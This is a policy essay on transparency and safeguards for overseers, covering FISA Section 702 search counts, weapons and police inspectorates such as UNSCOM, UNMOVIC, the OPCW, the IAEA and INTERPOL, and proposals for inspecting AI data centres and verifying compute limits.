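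Elizabeth Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told senators that agencies across the whole government made more than 13,000 known searches for Americans in 2024 (Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*). Adding the 7,845 search terms of the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Counterterrorism Center to the FBI's 5,518 gives 13,363. The other agencies' figure more than doubled from 3,755 the year before, while the FBI's fell. But the sum mixes counting methods, because the NSA counts every term it approved, including terms that no analyst used. The NSA also made 8,328 searches of metadata (such as who contacted whom) in 2025, counting repeats separately.

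The 2024 law can't explain most of the decline. The count had already fallen by 98% between 2021 and 2023, before Congress acted.

### Searches outside the count

The law's effect is hard to measure even after 2024, because the FBI had another way to reach the same messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes an "advanced filter function" in one FBI system. An agent could select a case file or a target's account, see a list of the people who had communicated with the target, then pick one of those people and read their messages.

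Justice Department lawyers concluded in February 2025 that picking a person from the results of an earlier search was a new search, with that person's account as the search term. If the person was American, the agent should have written down a reason and obtained approval. The lawyers had no historical data to show whether agents had followed the rules, and the FBI switched the tool off at their direction.

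The Brennan Center says that the Justice Department's overseers learned of the tool in August 2024, and it calls the true number of searches for that year "unknown and likely unknowable". The Volokh Conspiracy gives a more sympathetic account, based on the privacy board's staff report. It says that officials did not originally see the menu as making a separate search, and that the system now records its use as several searches. That suggests the FBI later restored the tool with a log. The mistake was plausibly innocent, since a programmer who adds a drop-down menu may not think of it as a search engine. Even so, agents could use the menu to read an American's messages without anyone checking why.

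A similar problem seems to have continued with other tools. On March 17, 2026, the court approved another year of collection, but the judge objected to filtering tools used by the FBI, the NSA and other agencies (Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026)). The New York Times reported that agencies would have to redesign the tools. The Justice Department decided to appeal (Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026)). The Brennan Center concludes that the 2025 counts for the FBI, NSA and CIA are all incomplete. Its evidence is weaker here than for the earlier tool because it relies on news reports about a ruling that is still classified.

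The uncounted searches probably don't change the overall picture since 2021, because they could hardly have replaced nearly three million search terms. The fall from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024 is much less certain. To cancel it, agents would have had to use the filter on about 51,600 uncounted terms in 2024 and none in 2023. That seems like a lot, but a much smaller number would still make the fall less impressive. The new rules also gave agents a reason to prefer the filter, because an ordinary search now required paperwork. Some of the rise in 2025 may even be good news, if agents returned to counted searches after the FBI switched the filter off.

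### What the audits found

The government has good evidence that agents follow the rules more often in ordinary searches. According to the fact sheet, officials review every search for an American, and 98.9% of those searches comply. The FBI immediately suspends the access of anyone involved in a violation while it investigates. The surveillance court said in March 2025 that the FBI "seems to be improving". In a set of local reviews, auditors found that 171 of 19,364 searches (0.9%) failed the standard, compared with 4.2% in reviews the court discussed a year earlier. One FBI division did much worse, with 46 failures in 396 searches. In the audits that the 2024 law requires, 31 of 4,732 searches for Americans (0.66%) failed.

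Goitein accepts that the rate of violations appears to have fallen, but objects that the rate leaves out the filter searches. She also notes that the Justice Department's inspector general thinks it is much too soon to treat the problem as solved. Auditors cannot see unlogged searches, so the true failure rate could be much higher than the one they measure. For example, if agents made 1,000 unlogged searches and 10% of them broke the rules, adding these to the 4,732 audited searches would raise the failure rate from 0.66% to about 2.3%.

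An audit can also miss logged searches that are mislabeled. For one quarter of 2024, the government reported 2,275 searches for Americans and 56 others wrongly recorded as not involving an American. Those mistakes are few, but the extra approval depends on the label, so an agent who wanted to avoid it could mislabel a search on purpose.

The audits probably improved ordinary searches, but they provide no evidence about searches made with the filter. The "100%" on the fact sheet could easily mislead a member of Congress who hadn't read page 40 of the court's opinion.

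### Adding drugs to the list

While officials tightened the rules on searches, Congress widened what agencies could collect. For years, the certifications covered foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The 2024 law expanded the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international production, distribution and financing of drugs that drive overdose deaths.

The government applied for a separate drugs certification, and the court refused it on February 20, 2025. The act requires intelligence concerning an American to be necessary to some national end, not just related to one, and the judge found that the procedures of the NSA and CIA should state this explicitly. The judge had no general objection to the new purpose. The government changed the procedures, and the court approved the certification on April 9. Only the NSA and CIA may acquire messages under it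 for their own use.

The court's refusal improved the protections for Americans but delayed the new purpose by just seven weeks. Section 702 still expanded, through an open vote in Congress, from spies and terrorists to part of what police normally investigate. Published opinions at least let outsiders see how the drug definition is developing. In March 2025 the court noted that the government was reading it more broadly than had been apparent from its earlier papers.

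### A slow sunset

A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The agency's supporters therefore have to win a vote to keep the power, whereas normally people who want to limit it have to pass a new law. Section 702 has had a sunset clause since Congress created it in 2008, but according to Goitein, few other surveillance powers have one.

The law was most recently due to expire on April 20, 2026. The Trump administration wanted to renew it unchanged for 18 months, while many members of both parties wanted agents to get a warrant before searching the data for Americans. An amendment requiring a warrant had failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie. Congress passed short extensions, and then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want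 to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for renewal then collapsed. The law lapsed on June 12.

Legislators had been willing to trust one set of officials with the power. Unlike most other safeguards, the end date let them reconsider once they saw who might control it next.

Surveillance continued after the law lapsed because orders issued under Section 702 stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. In March 2026, the court approved a year of collection, so agencies can continue until March 17, 2027, more than nine months after the lapse. Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. If Congress hasn't acted by the time collection ends, the government will generally need an individual order for each target.

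This delay is sensible because an abrupt end could cut off intelligence about a real plot during an argument over warrants. It also makes the deadline less threatening to both sides and lets officials plan around it. A week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order might replace some of the collection without another vote.

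In November, just after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, supporters of the Section 702 surveillance power hoped to renew it by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted the outgoing Congress to act because he expected the next one to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to achieving them. A deadline gives legislators a reason to bargain, but they can still put the result in a large bill that few members will reject over one clause.

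### What the deadline forced into the open

The approaching vote prompted the release of a lot of information. In March and April 2026, the FBI sent Congress its latest counts, officials issued their fact sheet, and the staff of the privacy board, which had lost its quorum, published a report. Some of this would have appeared anyway, since the 2024 law requires yearly figures from the FBI, but the vote made more people read them.

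It did not lead to the release of the court's March 2026 opinion on the filtering tools, the document legislators probably needed most. On April 30, Wyden agreed to a 45-day extension after the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee promised to ask the administration to release the opinion within 15 days (The Intercept (2026)). The administration refused. On June 3, Wyden (2026) told colleagues that he had described the findings in a classified letter, which senators and cleared staff could read at a secure office. Senators could then vote with some knowledge of the ruling, but voters couldn't judge how they had used that knowledge.

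A separate deadline also failed. The 2024 law gives officials 180 days to review significant court opinions for release. They published the March 2025 opinion after 178 days. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the 180 days for the 2026 opinion ended in mid-September without a release. In late October, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) was still accusing the government of breaking the law. Officials may have good reasons to hide some details of intelligence software, but the opinion became more damaging to them as the vote approached, and missing the deadline had no automatic consequence.

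Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that Wyden has also warned about a different interpretation of Section 702, which remains classified and which some reporters confused with the filter ruling. The government has also never published even a rough estimate of how many Americans' messages it collects. The search counts measure how often officials search the archive, not how much of it concerns Americans.

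### A testing framework that outsiders can't read

In August, White House officials finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier AI models but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). They planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

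Some details of the framework leaked through people briefed at the White House, who told reporters that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term (Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Next Web argues that secret thresholds, classified tests and a 30-day government preview together amount to a pre-release gate that companies can't publicly challenge.

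Officials have a reasonable case for keeping exact test questions on cyberattacks secret, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government. Those risks don't justify hiding who decides whether the framework covers a model, how long a review may take, or how a company can appeal. Officials could also publish how many models they tested and how many releases they asked companies to delay, since neither number would reveal any test questions.

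Without these rules, outsiders can't tell mission creep from ordinary use. If officials asked for 60 days next year, or used a review to press a company about a military contract, only participants would know this was unusual, and they may prefer to keep quiet. The government's AI testing centre has also stopped publishing its research, so readers can't use the centre's results to reconstruct the process.

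### What AI laws make overseers publish

AI laws generally require companies to publish much more than they require of the officials who supervise them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to release a report with each new frontier model. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services need only produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the safety incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that could endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

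These reports could show whether AI incidents are becoming more common, but not necessarily what officials did with the information. The law doesn't require the office to count how many incident reports it passed to federal agencies, name those agencies or describe any later use. The published reports could therefore look the same whether the office sent the Pentagon every incident report that year or none of them.

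The EU's AI Act has more reporting duties for officials, but many of the reports go to other officials. National governments must report to the European Commission each year on the fines they have imposed, and periodically on their regulators' money and staff. The Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It must also publish yearly reports on police use of live facial recognition in public places, based on combined national figures.

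The facial recognition reports come closest to the American search counts, because they concern how officials use an intrusive power. The act doesn't require the Commission to publish similar counts for its own powers over AI developers, such as how often it demands documents, evaluates a model or shares what it learned with another authority. The Commission could publish these figures voluntarily, and it would be easy to start now, while the numbers are small.

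### Figures for the example inspectorate

The inspectorate could publish these figures every six months:

| Figure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Searches of the register | Every action that shows an official a company's entry, including filters, alerts and exports |
| Improper searches | The number auditors found, with the number they checked and the number they didn't |
| Requests from other agencies | Received, granted and refused, by agency and stated purpose |
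| Sealed files opened | By type of file, with the number of requests that key holders refused |
| Stop orders | The number issued, the hours each lasted and how many a judge ended |
| Informal requests to delay a model | The number that staff put in writing, and who asked |
| Records past their deletion date | The total on a day that the auditor picks |
| Vacancies and spending | The totals on that same day |

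The first counting rule is meant to avoid the FBI's problem. It defines a search by what the official sees, so a programmer can't create an uncounted search by adding a menu. Publishing raw totals alongside the number of different companies searched would also show whether staff keep searching the same company.

An auditor can estimate how many searches are missing from the log by making test searches. Suppose the auditor makes 200 during the period, using every menu and export button, and finds only 150 of them in the log, or 75%. If the log contains 6,000 staff searches, the real number is probably nearer 6,000 ÷ 0.75 = 8,000. This assumes that test searches are as likely to be logged as real ones, which they won't be if staff favour the one button that leaves no record. The auditor should therefore publish the result for each tool separately.

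As with counts of training runs, a figure such as "one stop order, lasting nine days" may identify the company. Publishing a range such as "0 to 4" would protect the company but hide whether any order was issued, which readers most need to know. Delaying the details by six months seems better, provided that the count is published on time and a parliamentary committee gets the details immediately.

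The inspectorate's most intrusive powers could expire after five years. Its duty to publish and the companies' duty to report incidents should not expire, because a government that wanted to weaken the inspectorate could simply let them lapse. The law could also set a penalty for late publication: "The power to share findings with other agencies is suspended from the day a required report or court opinion is overdue until the day it appears. Warnings about a threat to life may continue." Officials who wanted to keep that power would then have a reason to publish even embarrassing figures.

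## International inspectors and police cooperation

A parliament can suspend a national agency's powers when its reports are late, and a court can enforce the suspension, but nobody has that authority over an international inspectorate. Its member states choose its director, fund it, lend it experts and supply much of its intelligence, and any of them may want something in return. The inspectorate usually also has immunity from national courts, so a company or person it harms often can't sue.

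Member states are tempted to use inspections for spying because inspectors can enter places that spies can't. An inspector looking for a hidden weapons factory has to learn who guards it and how the guards communicate, and a foreign air force would want the same information.

### Borrowed staff and a borrowed spy plane

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) started work in 1991, after the Gulf War. The Security Council told it to get rid of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, which many people expected to take about a year. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced UNSCOM, describes how the commission depended on voluntary help from governments. It had no formal budget at first, and its chairman spent much of his time asking governments for money. Governments also lent it almost all of its staff and went on paying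 them. The United States provided a U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours.

Using experts on loan got UNSCOM's first team into Iraq within two months. It also gave UNSCOM access to rare skills, since only a few countries had people who had produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk. But these experts still worked for employers in their home countries.

Iraq's deception made UNSCOM more dependent on governments. Iraqi officials destroyed weapons and records without witnesses and concealed the full biological weapons programme until 1995. The inspectors therefore turned from checking Iraq's declarations to detective work, which required intelligence that only governments could supply.

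### Listening to Saddam Hussein's guards

In 1995 Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine, proposed that Israeli intelligence provide radio scanners for inspectors to carry into Iraq. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, approved the missions in 1996. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a January 1999 Washington Post article that explains what happened next.

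Inspectors recorded the coded messages of Iraq's special security forces and delivered the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States. The decoded messages came back too late to help with a search in progress, but they showed Iraq's methods of concealment. The forces hiding the weapons also protected President Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone intercepting messages about the weapons would also hear about his security. Ekeus said he warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997.

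In March 1998 the United States took over and replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that sent the messages to the NSA. American officials gave UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy only the parts they considered relevant. UNSCOM could not check what they had left out. Its officials became so suspicious that Washington arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material.

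US officials confirmed all this in January 1999, after earlier denials. They called the extra intelligence a bonus and said it had been of little use against Saddam. But Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes newspaper reports, based on sources in the UN secretary-general's office, that information gained through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

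A more serious allegation followed in March. The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer writes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation differed from the earlier one because UNSCOM did not know about it and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons.

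CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman as saying that no intelligence "gathered to support UNSCOM" had been used to try to overthrow the Iraqi government. That denial would not cover messages gathered for some other reason. Butler had already denied the general charge of spying in January: "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" (RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999)). He, Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing about the antennas. They may well have been telling the truth, since a member state that hides an antenna in an inspectorate's equipment has a strong reason not to tell its chairman.

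The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others. The US government admitted keeping the surplus intercepts. The antenna story comes from unnamed officials and documents, although the White House declined to deny it directly. Ritter also claimed that the CIA had placed paramilitary officers on inspection teams, but he didn't offer proof of everything he said. In 2002 Ekeus, who had often criticised Iraq, said that the United States had tried to use the inspections for its own interests and had wanted to know where Saddam was hiding. The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors* notes that he was unclear about which incidents happened while he was in charge.

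Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998, and the last inspectors left in December, just before the air strikes, so the revelations did not end the inspections. Iraq had also obstructed UNSCOM since 1991, long before inspectors carried scanners. But the reports showed that Iraq's complaints about spying were at least partly right, which made it very hard to send the same organisation back. UNMOVIC's inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq had stopped its banned missile work once monitoring was fully running and resumed it only while inspectors were away.

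### What UNMOVIC changed

In early 1999 the Security Council asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim how to restart inspections. Eleven of its 20 members came from UNSCOM. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) gives the panel's view that the UN should employ more of the inspectors itself and that nobody should use the system for purposes the Security Council had not set.

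The Council then replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix. Its organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published, and its later practice differed from UNSCOM's in several ways:

- The UN employed and paid most of the staff. The UN Charter forbids its employees to take instructions from any government, and UNMOVIC could use experts paid by governments only in special circumstances, with the chairman's approval.
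- Intelligence could flow in but not out. Apart from the chairman, only one office could receive it from governments, though staff could ask questions to clarify what they got.
- UNMOVIC bought most of its own equipment, as well as commercial satellite images.
- It trained its own inspectors and kept a list of specialists from more than 50 countries whom it could call up on short UN contracts.

The panel had also suggested that a commission might consider Iraq's complaints about inspections. UNMOVIC got a group of commissioners, but under the plan they could only advise the chairman, who also ran their meetings.

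Critics thought the one-way rule would make inspectors less effective. The Institute for Science and International Security argued that governments need to hear whether their tips were right. If a defector names three hidden laboratories and inspectors find none, the government relying on him should know before it passes on more of his claims. UNMOVIC admitted that the rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing intelligence, but thought it strengthened the organisation's independence. Inspectors still received some useful information. The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the war, records Blix saying that intelligence had in one case led inspectors to documents.

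UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months, and Iraq never refused its inspectors entry, according to Arms Control Today's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. UNMOVIC found no undeclared chemical or biological weapons programme. After the March 2003 invasion, a US-led search team with far more time and freedom failed to overturn that finding. The team's former head told Congress that "we were almost all wrong", according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*.

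No evidence of spying comparable to the UNSCOM revelations has emerged about UNMOVIC, which suggests that the new rules helped. The rules alone don't explain Iraq's cooperation, because a large American army was gathering nearby. In January 2003 Saddam still accused the new inspectors of "intelligence work", though he gave no specific evidence (CBS News' *Saddam Sees Spies In Disguise*).

The reforms also left a gap in communications security. One member state helped provide the encryption for UNMOVIC's communications, and the inspectors knew that countries with advanced codebreakers might be able to read them. They accepted this risk because they mainly wanted to hide their plans from Iraq. Such a country could have learned a lot without placing an employee on an inspection team.

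### Managed access to chemical sites

The inspectors in Iraq could demand to see nearly anything because Iraq had lost a war. Countries that join a treaty voluntarily want to keep some secrets, so many treaties use managed access, which lets the inspected party shield agreed items while still showing that it complies.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The host may then remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to checking whether a sample contains a listed substance, without revealing what else is in it. It can also have inspectors visit a number of buildings they choose at random instead of all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever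 it has hidden does not violate the convention.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute. A host could easily interpret them more broadly than intended. The American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. But OPCW inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to declared sites, which suggests that companies can tolerate inspectors if the limits are clear.

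Other rules apply to what inspectors learn. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets the organisation require only the minimum information it needs for its work. The director-general must punish staff who break confidentiality and can waive their immunity in serious cases, so that a court can try them. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the organisation itself is not liable for leaks by its staff. A special commission hears disputes between a member state and the organisation over breaches of confidentiality. A chemical company whose formula has leaked would therefore have to persuade its government to take up the case.

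Punishing staff does not stop outsiders from trying to break in. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four military intelligence officers from Russia, a member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, near the organisation's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

Confidentiality can also hide internal disagreement. In 2019, leaked documents challenged the OPCW's findings on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. An inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, and the director-general stood by the Douma findings. An inspectorate needs a protected way for its experts to object, so that leaking is not their only alternative to staying silent.

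### Iran's accusations against the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement with a member state requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information. The agency may give details to its governing board and to staff who need them, but only as far as the job requires. The state must also consent to each inspector. Iran used this power in September 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

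On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists during the war. Iranian media had begun publishing documents that they said had been taken from Israel. The media claimed the documents showed the agency working closely with Israel and giving it the names of scientists whom Israel later killed. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left in early July. Some returned in August, but by the end of the year they had not visited the bombed enrichment sites.

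Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, rejected the suggestion that the agency had paved the way for the attack, and said its report on Iran had contained nothing new. The agency also had a complaint against Iran. In May 2025 it reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents, which Grossi said had happened some years earlier.

The agency clearly can't keep everything secret. Its restricted reports on Iran regularly reach journalists on the day member states receive them, and in 2012 it admitted that hackers had taken experts' contact details from an old server. But no independent party is known to have authenticated the Iranian documents, and there is no public proof that the agency gave Israel any scientist's name.

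The killings aren't good evidence of a leak, because Israel had other ways to learn the names. A 2007 Security Council sanctions list named some of the scientists, including Fereydoon Abbasi, whom Israel killed in June 2025. Israeli agents also stole a large archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Still, UNSCOM's history makes the accusation hard to dismiss outright, and the IAEA can't easily prove that a leak never happened. It could answer the accusation better if an outside auditor could examine its access logs and report who had opened the scientists' files.

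### How INTERPOL handles a wanted notice

INTERPOL connects police forces in 196 countries. It makes no arrests itself, but it issues "red notices" asking police everywhere to find a person and hold them for possible extradition. Article 3 of its constitution forbids any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character, but governments sometimes request red notices for exiled critics, usually by accusing them of fraud.

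A notice goes through these steps:

1. A country's national INTERPOL office sends a request with the arrest warrant and a summary of the facts.
2. A task force at INTERPOL's headquarters in France checks that the crime is serious enough and that the case isn't mainly political. It considers the offence, the suspect's position and the wider context.
3. If INTERPOL approves the request, police in all member countries can see the notice. The public can't see most of them.
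4. Each country decides what to do about it. Some treat a notice as grounds for arrest, while others require a warrant from their own courts.
5. The wanted person can ask a separate body, the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, to delete the notice.

INTERPOL has reformed much of this since 2016, when it set up the task force. A new statute in 2017 made the commission's decisions binding and gave it nine months to decide on deletion requests, though lawyers complain that it often takes longer. INTERPOL's policy is also to remove notices against refugees if the country they fled requested the notice.

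That policy did not protect Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia. Thai police arrested him in November 2018, when he arrived in Bangkok on his honeymoon, after INTERPOL had issued a notice at Bahrain's request. INTERPOL withdrew the notice within days. Deletions reach other countries' computers quickly, but they don't free people already in custody, and Thailand held him until February.

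The reforms matter more as the number of red notices grows. INTERPOL issued about 1,400 in 2001 and more than 12,000 in 2023. If reviewers wrongly approved 2% of notices at the 2023 volume, about 240 people a year would face arrest abroad.

Leaked files that the BBC and the French outlet Disclose reported on in January 2026 provide some of the best recent evidence on deletions. Over about a decade, at least 700 people wanted by Russia complained to the commission, and at least 400 of them had a notice or similar alert overturned. The figures show that the commission rules against a powerful member, and that hundreds of bad alerts got past the first check or predated it. The success rate of about 57% doesn't mean that most Russian requests were abusive, because people with a strong case are more likely to complain. Others may not learn that they are on a list until they reach an airport.

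After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, INTERPOL required it to send wanted-person alerts through headquarters instead of directly to other countries. Russia remained a member. INTERPOL is reluctant to expel any country because real criminals could then hide there.

Criminals can exploit the safeguards too. In June 2024, Moldovan police raided officials and others suspected of taking bribes to help wanted people escape red notices, partly by arranging for them to claim asylum. Protecting refugees from red notices gives fugitives a reason to make false asylum claims, so reviewers also need to check the asylum papers.

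### From drug money to charities

The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. The FATF writes standards, and teams of officials from other countries assess how well each government follows them. It can't fine anyone, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, which makes banks and investors wary. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

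The Financial Action Task Force's mandate has grown in steps, each with a decent reason. In 1996 it extended its standards from drug money to the proceeds of other serious crimes. It added terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2008. Member governments used to renew its mandate for fixed periods, but in 2019 they made it open-ended, giving up a regular occasion to ask whether the mandate had grown too broad.

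The FATF's standard on terrorist financing described charities as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse, and some governments used it to justify action against civil society groups. In 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for account information on 37 organisations and 20 people, including journalists and human rights groups. In December that year Turkey passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but which also gave the interior ministry wide new powers over associations. The ministry could now suspend association officials who were being prosecuted for terrorism offences, and Turkish prosecutors use terrorism charges very broadly.

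The task force's system encouraged both measures, although the task force had not asked for either. Governments lost marks for controls that were too weak, but for many years risked little by making them too harsh. A minister who wanted to investigate critics could justify it by saying that the country had to avoid the grey list.

The FATF eventually responded in 2016, when it dropped the claim that charities were particularly vulnerable and told governments to base their rules on actual risk. It began a project on the misuse of its standards in 2021, and in 2023 it revised the charity standard again to require focused and proportionate measures. Assessors are now supposed to check whether a government is disrupting legitimate charities. These changes are improvements, but the first came 15 years after the original standard, and revising the standard doesn't repeal laws that countries such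 as Turkey have already passed.

An AI treaty could cause the same problem if it graded countries only on how closely they monitored computing power. A government might then demand identity papers from everyone who rents even a single chip and claim that the treaty required it. The treaty should therefore set a maximum level of monitoring as well as a minimum. For example, it could forbid governments to cite the treaty as grounds for collecting the names of customers who rent less than a stated amount of computing power.

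### Who would inspect the data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examined how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. Many of the technical methods it described needed years of development. But if governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors might confirm what a data centre had computed by re-running part of a job in a facility that both sides trust, although such a facility would be hard to build.

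An international version of the example inspectorate would have a staffing problem like UNSCOM's. Most people who understand the largest AI data centres work for a few companies, many of them American or Chinese. Governments and companies would willingly lend experts, but the inspectorate should refuse most of these offers. It should instead employ its own inspectors for a single term of about seven years, at salaries competitive with the industry's, and bar them for two years afterwards from working for any company they inspected. Paying 200 inspectors $400,000 a year each would cost $80 million annually, less than a single large training run.

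Even under a UN-style contract, an inspector's home government can apply pressure if the inspector's parents still live there. Each team should therefore include people from rival countries, who all watch the same count and sign the same report. A host country could reject individual inspectors, but only up to a limit, such as one in ten on the list. Without a limit, it could exclude the most knowledgeable inspectors, as Iran has done.

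The inspectorate should also buy its own cameras and relays, have technicians from several countries open a random sample of them, and let the host examine spare units. These checks might have exposed antennas like those the Washington Post described, whereas a ban on sharing intelligence would not have.

Managed access would suit data centres, as long as the host didn't choose what to shield. Suppose a hall has 1,000 racks of computers, and 20 of them contain undeclared AI chips. If inspectors open 100 racks at random, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the host may keep any 20 racks closed, it can choose those 20, and the chance falls to zero. For each rack it wants to keep closed, the host should have to offer another test, such as measuring the rack's power use or letting one agreed inspector look inside.

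Inspectors also need to know what they can take home:

| Task | What leaves the site | What stays there |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Totals, and the serial numbers of the chips they sampled | Floor plans and customers' names |
| Watching for removals | An alert, and a fingerprint of the video | The video, under a seal from both sides |
| Re-running part of a job | Whether the result matched | Code, training data and model weights |
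| Interviewing staff | Notes, with a number instead of a name | Nothing that identifies who spoke |

Re-running a job could in practice mean moving code to a trusted facility in another building, and the "site" would then have to include that facility. Instruments that hide the measurements from the inspectors could leave even less in the middle column.

Interviews are the hardest case because they could produce a list of a country's best AI engineers. Such a list would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service and perhaps dangerous to the people on it, as it was for Iran's nuclear scientists. If interview records use numbers in place of names, a host government that held the list matching the two could identify and punish a whistleblower. The inspectorate should hold that list instead, under a separate key that can be used only when several officials from different countries agree.

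Intelligence should flow only into the inspectorate, through one office, as it did at UNMOVIC. The one exception would be that the inspectorate could tell a government whether its tip was "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "not checked", and nothing more. The inspectorate would need to limit how many of these questions a government could ask, because a government that could submit 500 addresses would get back a rough map of a rival's data centres.

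A panel outside the inspectorate would have to judge complaints. INTERPOL's commission is a better model for this than the OPCW's, because individuals can apply to it without their government's help. An AI panel could likewise hear from companies and engineers as well as states. Its members should not receive the inspectorate's findings in their other jobs. Europol had this conflict when it judged requests for SWIFT data, because it also received intelligence drawn from that data. The panel would need the power to read access logs, order the inspectorate to delete files, and remove an inspector or a device.

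Inspections should continue while the panel considers a complaint. Iraq and Iran both used accusations of spying to justify shutting inspectors out, and if a treaty paused inspections after every accusation, anyone with something to hide could stop them by making one. The panel could give a preliminary ruling within 72 hours, and could meanwhile have a suspicious camera switched off if the inspectors replaced it.

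A ruling against a powerful member would be much harder to enforce. The United States faced no formal penalty for what it did through UNSCOM, and no panel could force the United States or China to give up information they had already obtained. The treaty could at least suspend the offender's right to supply equipment and staff, and require the panel to publish its finding even if the offender objected.

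## Technical checks that reveal only compliance

The safeguards described so far mostly let someone on the overseer's side see sensitive material, then rely on a law, a colleague or an auditor to prevent misuse. Cryptographers and arms control researchers have worked on checks in which the inspector learns only whether the other side kept a rule, and so has no other secrets to pass on.

### Checking one rule

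Suppose a law says that a training run must use less than 10^26 operations. The developer is willing to show that it complied, but not to reveal the exact total, which would help a competitor guess the size of its next model. A check could go like this:

1. During the run, the developer logs how many chips are working and how fast, and regularly saves a copy of the half-trained model.
2. Every day it sends the inspectorate a fingerprint of that day's log, with a secret random number mixed in. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the developer can no longer change the log unnoticed.
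3. After the run, the inspectorate picks some days at random. A computer that both sides trust loads the saved models from those days, repeats part of the training and compares the result with the log.
4. If everything matches, the same computer adds up the operations and releases one bit, which means either "under the limit" or "not under the limit".

If 20,000 chips each run for 90 days at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, they perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations in total, but the inspectorate learns only that the total is under the limit. The developer has to commit to its logs before it knows which days the inspectorate will pick. Otherwise, it could keep honest logs for those days and invent the rest.

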